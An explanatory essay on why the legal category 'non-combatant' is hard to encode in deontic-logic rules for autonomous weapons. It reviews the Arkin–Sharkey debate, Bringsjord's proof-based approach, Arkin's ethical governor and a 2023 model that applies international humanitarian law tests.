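# Why "Non-combatant" Is Hard to Write into Machine-Readable Rules for the Laws of War

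## A prohibition and the category it depends on

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbid attacks on people who are not fighting. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Since the mid-2000s, several computer scientists and roboticists have tried to write such rules in a formal language that a program can apply without a human reading them. "Non-combatant" is hard to express in such a language, although "forbidden" and "obligatory" are fairly easy. A good part of the argument over whether a machine could obey the laws of war is about this difficulty.

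Suppose an armed robot's software contains the rule "attacking a non-combatant is forbidden". The robot's camera shows a man walking near a road with a long object on his shoulder. The rule is clear and has no exceptions to weigh, but it contains nothing that helps classify the man. The object may be a rifle, a spade or a length of pipe. If it is a rifle, he may be a soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his animals, or a fighter on his way to surrender. The prohibition covers him in only some of these cases, so the program needs another way to determine whether it applies.

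In logical notation the rule looks like this:

∀x (NonCombatant(x) → F Attack(x))

That is, for every x, if x is a non-combatant, then it is forbidden to attack x. The F is a deontic operator, a symbol for "forbidden"; similar symbols stand for "obligatory" and "permitted". NonCombatant is a predicate, which names a category. The set of things to which a predicate applies is its extension, which here must be everyone whom an attacker may not directly target at that moment. This includes civilians, and also soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. (Lawyers also use "non-combatant" in narrower senses, but the prohibition requires the broad one.) A program can reason correctly with the formula without being able to identify who belongs to the extension. Another component must supply the statement that a particular person is or is not a non-combatant. The component usually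 proposed is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to a category with a score, usually after training on examples that people have labelled.

Armed forces also work under rules of engagement, which are orders that state when a particular force may use its weapons and may be stricter than the law. Writing these into the robot adds formulas but no way to identify civilians, which the robot would need to follow an order to hold fire when civilians are close by.

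### How the dispute began

Attempts to give robots ethical rules in logical form began outside weapons research. The contents list of a 2005 autumn symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) includes a paper on ethical robots "via Mechanized Deontic Logic". Another contribution, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), took its method from Kant. It proposed that a machine could sort possible actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory ones by testing whether the maxim behind each action is consistent. Both titles suggest that the interest lay in the verdicts and the reasoning that leads to them.

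The fullest early statement came a year later from three researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, partly funded by a US Air Force laboratory. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove to be permissible. People first choose an ethical code, and logicians translate it into a deontic logic, which has operators for duty and permission. The robot then searches for a proof before it acts. If it finds no proof either way, it stops and humans decide. The approach is attractive as a basis for trust because a proof covers every case that meets its premises, while a robot that has passed a thousand tests may still fail the next one.

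Bringsjord and his colleagues use a hospital as their worked example. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, a second could withhold an expensive painkiller, and the logic shows which of four candidate codes rules out both actions. The formulas need predicates such as "patient" and "medication", which are easy to apply in a hospital because staff have already admitted the patient and labelled the drug. The code for a military robot, they write, would have to prohibit harming non-combatants, except perhaps in very special cases. They add that this creates a need for an "ontology", an inventory of the kinds of things and actions on a battlefield, but they do not build one. When they sketch a formal version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, the formula contains the expression Human(y) but doesn't specify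 how to decide which objects are human.

That omission is tolerable for Asimov's law, but in the case of the man by the road nearly everything is missing, because nobody registers people's status on a battlefield. Bringsjord and colleagues close with three threats to their method: people who fail in their duties, the slowness of automated proof, and situations for which nobody can formulate a code at all. They advise strongly against putting robots into life-or-death situations where experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English. The rule of distinction is easy to express in clear English, but the robot still cannot apply it without a premise about whether the man is a combatant.

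Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the idea to lethal robots. Paul Hyman reports in Communications of the ACM that Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, much less than his earlier defence grants. Arkin spent the first year on a survey of opinion, the second on design, and the third on building and testing a prototype. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the product as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The survey went to roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the general public. Of those who answered, 56% rejected the taking of human life by an autonomous robot, and their main worry about robots in war was the risk to civilians.

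Arkin's reason for going ahead was the record of human soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin argues that a robot feels no anger or need for revenge, and that because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot. He claims only that such a robot could do better than people, not that it would be perfect. Many of the failings he lists are failures of will by people who knew who the non-combatants were. A fixed prohibition is a sensible remedy for those failings, but it helps less when a soldier honestly cannot tell who is a non-combatant.

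Arkin's list of remaining "daunting problems" includes translating international protocols into representations a machine can use and, as a separate item, perception good enough to establish "combatant-noncombatant status". In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) suggested that engineers need not build a truly ethical robot, since one that complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement would be enough. They added in brackets that this might be less simple than it looks.

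### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told Scientific American in early 2008 that the laws of war require an attacker to discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and that he could "see no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us". *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, the article that quotes him, notes that computers could not yet pick out a cow in a picture of a barnyard.

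Sharkey (2009) set out the argument more fully the next year in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*. He argues that because a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, a robot could be given the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". The instruction would work if, and only if, the robot could also be given a clear definition of a civilian, and Sharkey finds no definition in the law that would give a machine the information it needs. On his reading, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, while the 1977 protocol that supplements it defines a civilian negatively, as someone who is not a combatant. He says the law lacks a specification of "civilianess".

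Sharkey's objection about sensing would hold even with a perfect definition. The robot would still need the relevant facts, and it has only sensors such as cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers, which might establish that something is a human being but not much more. He grants that the problem would shrink in a conventional war in which every combatant wore a clearly marked uniform or, better still, a radio tag. But the armed forces wanted robots largely for fighting insurgents, who wear neither. In that kind of war, he argues, one has to understand people's intentions and predict what they will do from cues that can be very subtle. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

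The example of the children supports his point well, because the camera would correctly detect a weapon but the conclusion most people would draw from it would be wrong. The burial example fits less well. Fighters may well remain lawful targets at a funeral, and Sharkey seems to have in mind occasions when shooting would be inappropriate, some of which would be legal. A rule that protects non-combatants would not cover all of these occasions even if the robot recognized everybody perfectly.

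By 2012 the objection had a third part. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that robots lack adequate sensing, a definition of a civilian that could be translated into code, and the battlefield awareness or common-sense reasoning that a person brings to a doubtful case. To illustrate how little existing weapons could distinguish, he cites the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if the database does not list it as friendly. This check separates friendly radars from others, but it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

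The same article turns to Arkin's software, which Sharkey calls a "back-end system" because everything in it depends on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. He borrows a warning from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who had complained about colleagues giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics because they describe what the programmer hopes for, and he advised using a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Sharkey applies this to the words "ethical" and "humane", but it also applies to the predicate in the prohibition. If G0034 replaced NonCombatant throughout, every proof would still hold, so something outside the logic has to connect the symbol to surrendering soldiers and farmers with spades.

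Sharkey's remarks about cows and barnyards are out of date, since programs now easily find cows in photographs. He did allow for some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. His argument from definition does not depend on how well machines can see, but it has two weaknesses. First, a programmer can write "not a combatant" in one line once "combatant" is defined, so the difficulty lies in defining "combatant". Second, Sharkey assumes that somebody has to write the category down, but a classifier can learn to sort images without a definition if people have labelled its examples correctly. It is uncertain whether people could label examples of this category correctly.

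### Three questions

George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was already writing of "the Arkin-Sharkey debate" in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013). Arkin and Sharkey were often answering different questions rather than giving opposite answers to the same one, so it helps to consider the questions separately.

Asking whether the rule can be formalized means asking whether a logic can express a prohibition, combine it with orders and exceptions, and draw the right conclusions. This question concerns the operator and the structure of the formula. Bringsjord and his colleagues worked on it, as did Arkin, with less elaborate tools. Arkin told an interviewer for Robohub that his group had mostly used ordinary first-order predicate logic, since so many of the rules are already explicit. Sharkey hardly disputes that one can write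 the conditional; his complaint is about the "if" part. In *Killing Made Easy*, a book chapter from the same period, he describes Arkin's constraints as a collection of if-then statements and asks how the robot would tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards.

*Can the category be defined?* The issue is whether anyone, lawyer or programmer, can state conditions that cover all the people the law protects and nobody else. Better sensors do not help, because someone who knew every physical fact about the man by the road would still need to know which of those facts count and what else would have to be true of him. This question is the easiest to overlook. Arkin's list of open problems includes representing the law and perceiving who is a combatant. It does not name the definition as a separate difficulty, although the entry on representing the law could be read as including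 it.

A good definition may not help anyone recognize a case from a distance. "Has decided to surrender" is clear enough, but a camera records only what the man does with his hands. People can also recognize a category they can't define. A villager can often tell at once which people on the road are neighbours and which are fighters, but could not write down how.

Answering yes to one question therefore doesn't settle the other two, and in much of the early dispute one side answers yes to the first while the other answers no to the second or third. Showing that a robot reasons correctly from "this is a non-combatant" to "hold fire" provides evidence only about the formula. A classifier that reliably detects rifles provides evidence about recognition, but only of rifles.

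Lucas tries to avoid the difficulty of defining "non-combatant" by judging machines on their performance. He argues that machines need only comply with the law, not be ethical, and that they qualify if they demonstrably do as well as humans at similar tasks in similar circumstances. This standard, which he calls the Arkin test, is a reasonable way to deal with recognition because it doesn't require machines to be more perfect than soldiers, or anyone to write a definition into the machine. But to count the errors made by machines and humans, the examiners must decide whether each person in the trial was a non-combatant. Where they disagree about someone's status, they have no score to compare.

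## What "obligatory" and "forbidden" can and cannot do in a formal rule

A logic can express the prohibition, which makes this the easiest of the three questions. The tools come from deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a symbolic discipline in 1951. The basic relations between obligation and permission are much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), versions of them appear in William of Ockham and, quite explicitly, in Leibniz.

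The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, usually starts from a single operator. O p means that p is obligatory, and the other two operators follow by definition:

F p = O ¬p (p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory)

P p = ¬O ¬p (p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory)

Together, the definitions make "permitted" equivalent to "not forbidden". The system adds ordinary propositional logic and a few principles about duty. Under one principle, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent (if O(p → q) and O p, then O q). Another is the no-conflict axiom, O p → ¬O ¬p, under which nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

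Logicians usually explain the operators with possible worlds, which are ways things could go. An act is obligatory if it happens in every world that is acceptable under the norms in force, permitted if it happens in at least one such world, and forbidden if it happens in none. The no-conflict axiom holds as long as at least one world is acceptable, since an act can't both happen and fail to happen in the same world.

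This fixes how the three words relate to each other, but not which acts are forbidden. Someone has to specify those by adding rules, such as the prohibition on attacking non-combatants. Standard deontic logic has no expression for "every x", so that rule uses one from first-order logic. From here on, NC is short for NonCombatant.

### One prohibition, line by line

Let m be the man walking near the road with a long object on his shoulder, and suppose the classifier has labelled him a non-combatant. A program can then reason as follows:

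1. ∀x (NC(x) → F attack(x)) (the rule)
2. NC(m) (the label)
3. NC(m) → F attack(m) (line 1 applied to m)
4. F attack(m) (from lines 2 and 3)
5. O ¬attack(m) (definition of F)
6. ¬O attack(m) (no-conflict axiom)

Line 6 is useful because it makes an order to attack the man contradict what the program has already proved. The first four lines use no principle of deontic logic. A program could treat "forbidden to attack" as one more property, like "tall", and still reach line 4, which helps explain why Arkin's group could work mostly in first-order logic.

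The example now includes two soldiers. One, s, is firing a rifle, and the other, w, lies badly wounded behind a wall. The man by the road, m, turns out to be a farmer with a spade. The law therefore protects m and w but not s, so the correct extension of NC is {m, w}.

Suppose the program uses the extension {s} instead. It can no longer write line 2 for the farmer, but it can write NC(s), and the same six lines with s in place of m validly prove that attacking the soldier is forbidden. The rule now protects the soldier, the only person an attacker could lawfully shoot, and no longer protects the farmer or the wounded man.

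If the extension of "non-combatant" is empty, the rule is trivially true of everybody, because nobody meets its "if" part, and a robot could shoot all three people without breaking it. If the extension contains all three, the robot may shoot nobody. The rule, axioms and inference steps are the same whichever extension is used.

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity depends on the argument's form, so it doesn't depend on who NC applies to, and a proof checker would accept both the proof about the farmer and the proof about the soldier. The rule protects the right people only if line 2 is also true, and deontic logic cannot establish whether it is.

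### A person with no label

A classifier can also fail to label somebody. Suppose it correctly labels the farmer NC and the soldier C, where C(x) means x may lawfully be attacked at this moment, but gives no label to the wounded man, who is half hidden by the wall.

The program can prove that attacking the farmer is forbidden. It can't prove anything about attacking the soldier, because the rule only forbids attacks on non-combatants and doesn't permit attacks on anyone else. It can't prove anything about attacking the wounded man either. The designers have to add something before the robot may fire at all, and they have two obvious choices.

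With default permission, the program treats an attack as permitted unless it can prove that the attack is forbidden. With default prohibition, it holds fire unless it can prove that the attack is permitted, which requires a further rule, ∀x (C(x) → P attack(x)).

| Person | Actual status | Label | Default permission | Default prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (m) | Protected | NC | Hold fire | Hold fire |
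| Soldier (s) | Lawful target | C | May attack | May attack |
| Wounded soldier (w) | Protected | None | May attack | Hold fire |

The two systems treat the labelled people identically and differ only over the wounded man. In standard deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so attacking him must be either forbidden or permitted, but the program cannot prove which. Under default permission, the program treats the attack as permitted because it has found no prohibition. This does not follow from the definition, which requires that no prohibition exist.

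Logicians call an act weakly permitted when no prohibition of it can be derived, and strongly permitted when some norm grants the permission. Governatori (2025) gives the treatment of weak permission as an example of the challenges facing formal systems that weigh arguments about what is obligatory.

For a weapon, default prohibition is the better choice, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires attackers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. But the default helps only when the system has no label. If the classifier wrongly returns C(w), perhaps because the camera detects the uniform but not the wound, the program proves P attack(w) and the default does not apply. It also never applies if the classifier must always choose between two labels.

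There is a subtler problem with C. A lawful target has to be a fighter who has not surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds, so a fuller version of the rule would be:

∀x (Fighter(x) ∧ ¬HorsDeCombat(x) → P attack(x))

The program can apply this rule to the soldier only if it has the premise ¬HorsDeCombat(s). If it accepts that premise whenever its sensors detect no sign of injury or surrender, it reintroduces the default permission that the rule set was meant to exclude. If it requires positive proof that the soldier is not giving up, it will probably never fire. Human soldiers face the same choice and settle it by judging what signs they could have expected to see.

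Designers could instead write the default into the prohibition itself. Some deontic logics let a duty depend on what the agent knows, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of clothes that you ought not to buy, given what you know about how they were made. With K for "the system knows that", the rule becomes:

∀x (¬K C(x) → F attack(x))

This rule forbids an attack on anyone whom the robot does not know to be a lawful target. In most logics of knowledge, though, K p implies that p is true, so the robot complies only if its labels are right, which it has no independent way to check. Replacing K with B, for "believes", lets the robot check its compliance against its own records, but it then complies even when it attacks someone it wrongly believes to be a lawful target.

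### Contradictory premises and broken rules

Deontic logic has a long list of paradoxes, and most of them don't affect this rule. Two do.

The first arises when premises conflict. Suppose a commander orders an attack on everyone near a vehicle while the farmer is standing beside it. The order gives O attack(m), but the rule gives ¬O attack(m). In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including P attack(w). Dropping the no-conflict axiom isn't enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the remaining principles would still make every act obligatory once two obligations conflict, a result known as deontic explosion. Contradictory labels cause similar trouble. If one camera returns NC(m), another returns C(m), and the program also contains the statement that nobody is both, it can again prove anything.

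This is a problem for a robot that acts on whatever it can prove permissible, because faulty premises can let it prove too many actions permissible as well as too few. The designers would need to check the premises for consistency before relying on any permission, or use one of the logics built to tolerate conflicts. Those logics avoid the explosion by giving up some inferences, including a few that look reasonable.

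The second paradox, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, concerns what someone should do after breaking a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate it with a surgeon, but it also applies to the farmer. The robot ought not to attack him. It ought to be that, if it doesn't attack him, it doesn't call a medical team. If it does attack him, it ought to call one. The fourth statement is that it has attacked him. The first two statements imply that the robot ought not to call a medical team, and the last two imply that it ought to. The four statements are therefore contradictory in standard deontic logic, even though the situation could easily arise when a robot shoots someone because of a wrong label and the label is then corrected.

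Bringsjord and his colleagues listed this as a problem for their method and were working on logics that could handle it. The usual remedy is a two-place operator for conditional duties, "q is obligatory given p", though logicians disagree about which inferences it should allow. A careful designer can probably work around these difficulties with the operators.

### What the logicist programme proves

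Bringsjord and his colleagues chose default prohibition, so their robot would find no proof that attacking the wounded man is permissible and would leave the decision to people. This is a considerable strength of the 2006 proposal, even given Sharkey's objection.

The proposal divides the robot's premises into three sets of formulas. One contains the ethical code, one describes the particular setting, such as the hospital's floor plan, and one is the ontology, which Bringsjord and colleagues call "ethics-free" because it covers things like time, events, actions and agents. It is hard to see where "non-combatant" would go. The prohibition belongs to the code, and the statement that the farmer is a non-combatant looks like a fact about the setting. But the formulas that give the predicate its meaning would have to go into the ontology, and they could hardly be free of ethics or law, because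 calling someone a non-combatant is partly a legal conclusion.

In the hospital example, people supply nearly all the content. They write the four candidate codes, each as a conditional of the form "if this code is in force, this robot ought to see to it that life support continues". They name the two harmful actions and rank the four possible outcomes, from harm to both patients to harm to neither. They also assume that the robots carry out a certain strict class of obligations. The program then checks, for each code, whether the best outcome is provable. Given these premises, it proves that one of the codes protects both patients.

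Later work from the same laboratory formalized much more of ethics. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes a principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. In its simple version, the doctrine allows such an act if the agent doesn't intend the harm, the harm is not the means of achieving the good effect, and the benefit is significantly greater than the harm. The doctrine is a traditional way of excusing civilian deaths that an attacker in war foresees but does not intend.

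Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for what an agent knows, believes, perceives and intends, as well as a two-place operator for obligation. They tested it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it, which kills him. The program proved that switching complies with the doctrine and that pushing does not.

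The two cases differ only in whether the harm is a means of saving the other two people. To test this, the program removes every formula that mentions the third person and checks whether the other two still survive. Switching the trolley still saves them if he is absent from the side track, but the trolley kills them if he is not there to be pushed, so in that version his death is a means of saving them. The scenarios needed 39 and 38 formulas, and simulating each action took about a second.

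This formalization is substantial, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied several parts of it by hand. They provided the symbols for being dead, for a position on the track, and for switching and pushing. They set the value of each death at −1 and required a net benefit of more than 0.5. They also wrote in the duty to save the two people, although they would have preferred the agent to derive it from more basic premises. The program never has to determine anyone's status, because all three people count equally.

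In a military version, however, the values would depend on NC, because a civilian's death would count as a bad effect of the attack, while an enemy fighter's death might be its purpose. Wrongly labeling the wounded soldier a combatant would move his death from the bad effects to the good ones. The program would then apply the doctrine correctly, but to an inaccurate list of effects.

The 2017 system is also more permissive than the 2006 proposal in one respect. The earlier robot needed a proof that an act was permissible. The 2017 system's first condition is that the act is not forbidden, and it treats this as met when it can't prove that the act is forbidden. On the natural reading of that condition, an attack on the unlabelled man would meet it, because the program can't derive a prohibition without a label. The remaining conditions might still rule the attack out, but only if somebody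 had listed his death among the bad effects.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the same calculus had also been used to model several versions of double effect, weakness of will and virtue ethics. A robot with all of these would have far more moral concepts than the six-line proof requires, but it would still need someone or something to tell it that the man by the road is a farmer.

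### Perception as a separate problem

A defender of the logicist programme can accept nearly all of this and deny that it is an objection. Reasoning and perception are different engineering problems, and engineers routinely solve such problems separately. A calculator is useful even though it can't check whether its user has read the electricity meter correctly. On this view, roboticists should build the best classifier they can, and a proof will still guarantee that the robot doesn't misuse the labels it receives.

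Work on weapons often follows this division of labour. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, write that the prohibitions, permissions and obligations in the laws of war can be formalized in deontic logic. They describe distinction itself as an ability. In their worked example, an armed drone comes upon an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The decision whether to fire begins after the drone has identified the convoy as hostile.

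The reply is right that a proof rules out one class of errors, in which the robot has correct labels and still draws the wrong conclusion from them. A proof can also expose a conflict between an order and the law before anyone fires, and it leaves a record. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that deontic logic is more transparent than deep learning, which may give good results but no explanation of them. After a wrongful attack, investigators could read the proof and find that the reasoning was sound and line 2 was false. They might never learn that much from a single neural network that went directly from camera image to trigger.

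But the guarantee is only as reliable as the labels. If one in ten of the people the classifier labels as lawful targets is really a farmer, then one in ten of the attacks the robot proves permissible is an attack on a farmer, and better proofs will not change that figure. The comparison with the calculator also assumes a meter reading that anyone can check, and no such reading exists for the status of the man by the road.

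The label is also uncertain to some degree, and ordinary logic can't represent that uncertainty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their system has no mechanism for it. *Strength Factors* (2017), another paper on the same family of logics, proposes one. Such a system could carry doubt about a premise through to the conclusion, so that the robot ended with a weakly supported permission instead of an unqualified one. That would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to supply the initial degree of doubt and decide how much doubt should rule out firing.

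The separation also leaves no one responsible for defining the label NC, though the engineers who build the perception system need to be told what it means. In the interview with Weng, Arkin sums up the relevant law as "if you see a civilian, you should not shoot them". But being a civilian is a legal status, which a person can't see the way they can see a spade or a uniform. A logician can treat NC as an input and a vision engineer can treat it as a specification from someone else, so both can do excellent work without deciding what it covers.

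The most serious difficulty comes from the programme's own argument for proof. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to test results as a ground for trust, particularly where lives are at stake, but nobody can prove from axioms that the man by the road is a non-combatant. We can gain confidence in the classifier only by testing it on many examples and hoping that the next person resembles them. Trust in the robot as a whole therefore rests on test results for a judgement in which a mistake would kill someone.

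Arkin and colleagues seem to accept this. They say the claim that a weapon acts ethically cannot be proved directly, and they propose to assess the weapon by breaking that claim into smaller ones that observations can support. The observations come from many simulated variants of a mission and include data on how the weapon senses its targets.

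## Two designs that take the category as given

Two research groups have designed complete decision systems around the laws of war, in enough detail to show where the label enters and how the program uses it. Arkin's laboratory built a prototype called the ethical governor for its Army project and ran it in simulation. The more recent *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that allows much more use of machine learning. Unlike the six-line proof about the farmer, both designs also weigh harm to civilians against military gain. But in both, another component has to classify the people on the ground before the program can apply the legal rules.

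### The ethical governor

The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version is a bolt-on component between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It checks each lethal action the software proposes and either allows or blocks it, but it can't start an attack itself.

The governor stores its rules as "constraints", which are records with a fixed set of fields. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give an example that protects cultural landmarks:

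| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The "prohibition" field puts the constraint on the list of conditions that rule out an attack, whereas "obligation" would put it on the list of conditions under which orders require an attack. The origin and descriptions are for human readers. The program decides the case by evaluating the logical form. The expressions on either side of AND are atoms, which means that the program treats each as true or false and cannot break it down further.

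The proximity atom is easier to supply. Staff can list the landmarks before a mission, enter their positions on a map and choose a distance that counts as near. Nobody can prepare a similar list for TargetDiscriminated, which ought to be true only when the robot has correctly identified what it sees as an enemy target. If the target is a person, the robot has to tell a combatant from a non-combatant to set that atom correctly.

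Translating the rule into logical form also changed its content. The full description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on a target near it. The robot therefore may not attack an enemy soldier beside a museum, even though the description doesn't mention him. Arkin's group may well have chosen the more cautious rule deliberately. The entry in the "type" field would be the same for either rule.

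When the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. An evidence generator converts sensor data, mission information and the proposed action into assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and posts them where the other components can read them. It does this afresh in every cycle.
2. A constraint interpreter retrieves the active constraints. Those from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement sit in a short-term memory for the current mission.
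3. The interpreter checks the prohibitions. If the assertions make any of them true, the governor suppresses the attack.
4. The interpreter checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. If none of them is true, the governor again suppresses the attack.
5. If the proposal survives both checks, another component looks for a way of attacking that keeps harm to civilians acceptably low. If it finds none, the governor suppresses the attack.

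After a suppression, the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor reports the constraint responsible to the planning software.

The obligation check makes the governor stricter than standard deontic logic, in which whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The governor lets the robot attack only if no prohibition applies and the robot's orders require the attack. It also checks these constraints only once the target counts as "sufficiently discriminated", so the wounded man whom the classifier failed to label would be safe.

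The prohibitions offer less protection when information is missing. If the interpreter treats a missing assertion as false, as programs of this kind usually do, a hospital missing from the map triggers no prohibition. The same gap affects soldiers who surrender. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, one branch of the procedure has the governor change the person's status to non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. But the program reaches that branch only after a prohibition has blocked the attack, so an earlier assertion must already have recorded the surrender. The example assertions that Arkin's group give cover the target's identification, type and location, but not surrender.

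### How a score becomes a fact

The governor receives its information about people from the robot's perceptual system, as a pair (p, λ). Here p is a perceptual class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is a measure of how certain the system is. For each relevant class, somebody sets a threshold τ before the mission begins, and the robot may not engage a target whose certainty falls below it. (How high to set such a threshold is a separate problem.)

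Suppose the threshold for combatants is 0.9 and the perceptual system returns (combatant, 0.8) for the man by the road. The governor holds fire, and the robot can try to get a better view. If the new view raises the certainty to 0.93, the evidence generator can assert TargetDiscriminated. The legal reasoning then treats the man the same as a uniformed soldier with a score of 0.99.

The design depends on λ being an accurate measure and on p being the right class. When Arkin's group first described the governor, they called accurate discrimination despite the fog of war "a major assumption of this research". They expected to use probabilistic methods to combine evidence about a target but had not yet chosen them. In the later article, Arkin and colleagues concede that such discrimination is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they believe that machines will eventually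 do it better than people. They argue that robots can compute faster, sense a wider range of things than humans can, and draw on networked data from more viewpoints than any soldier could take in.

These are good reasons to expect a robot to become better than a soldier at telling a rifle from a spade, but they have no bearing on why the man is carrying a rifle or whom the designers should classify as a combatant.

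### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the prototype in a simulator called MissionLab, using a drone that patrolled a fixed route. They set the drone's controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it had identified, so that the governor would have something to restrain. They published two scenarios in detail.

In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside an area where its orders allow attacks. The controller proposes an attack, the evidence generator flags the target as close to a cultural landmark, and the governor suppresses the attack because of the constraint in the table above.

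The result shows that the interpreter can retrieve a constraint, match it with the assertions and stop the controller. The designers had already classified the people as enemy soldiers and the cemetery as a cultural landmark, although the constraint's description refers to buildings. A real funeral would probably include widows, children and a cleric, but the listed assertions describe the group as a muster. Sharkey used insurgents burying their dead as an example of a scene that needs human understanding, but the governor holds fire here because the people are standing in a cemetery. The landmark constraint would not apply to the same funeral in an open field.

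In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applies at first, and an order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack. The governor then searches for a way to attack without damaging either building. It finds one, but the attack could kill someone in the taxi. The governor allows it because the convoy is important enough to justify limited harm under a table of values that the designers call purely hypothetical.

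This is a more demanding test, because the program has to reject some options and choose among the rest. The governor uses the category "non-combatant" twice, first to decide whether the convoy is a target and then to count the people the attack might kill by accident. In the simulation, everyone in the taxi counts as a non-combatant and everyone in the convoy as an enemy. The taxi could be carrying lookouts for the convoy, or one of the trucks could be carrying a captured nurse, but the calculation includes neither possibility.

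The category returns after the attack as well. Arkin and colleagues added an "ethical adaptor", which keeps a number that they call guilt, while stressing that the robot feels nothing. They compute it as

guilt = a(β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the damage, including the number of dead non-combatants, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a is a scaling factor, which is lower for more important missions. As guilt accumulates, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons, then the others. In their example, the robot attacks an enemy unit and expects no civilian deaths, but ground forces find two dead non-combatants, so the robot's guilt rises.

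This feedback could make a robot more careful after it underestimates a blast, but it is less help when the robot mislabels a person. If the robot kills the farmer because it labeled him a fighter, the count of dead non-combatants stays at zero unless someone on the ground corrects the record. Without that correction, the adaptor has no evidence of the mistake.

### A separate filter for distinction

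Zurek and colleagues respond to critics who say that a machine could never apply principles such as distinction and proportionality. They start from the targeting cycle, the sequence of assessments that NATO commanders make before an attack, and extract its legal tests. In their model, a "decision" combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it, and the system must find the decisions that are both lawful and useful.

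The model has a cognitive part and a reasoning part. The cognitive part lists the available decisions, predicts their results with probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians. From these it calculates an expected score for each decision. If s is the situation, d a decision, r a possible result and v(r) the score of that result, then

expected score of d = Σ p(r | s, d) · v(r)

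The reasoning part applies five explicit tests to the decisions. Three come from the 1977 protocol. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one least dangerous to civilians. The expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage, and the attacker must keep it as low as feasible. The other two tests reject decisions that use weapons forbidden by treaty or fall short of the commander's goals. The system ranks the decisions that pass all five tests by military advantage. If none pass, it cannot propose a lawful attack that would meet the commander's goals.

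The division lets designers use opaque methods, such as neural networks, in the cognitive part while keeping the legal tests readable. Zurek and colleagues defend this by pointing to human practice. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but few could say exactly how much weight they gave to one more injured waiter, and the law requires only that the overall judgement be reasonable. So designers needn't explain the model's weights in detail either.

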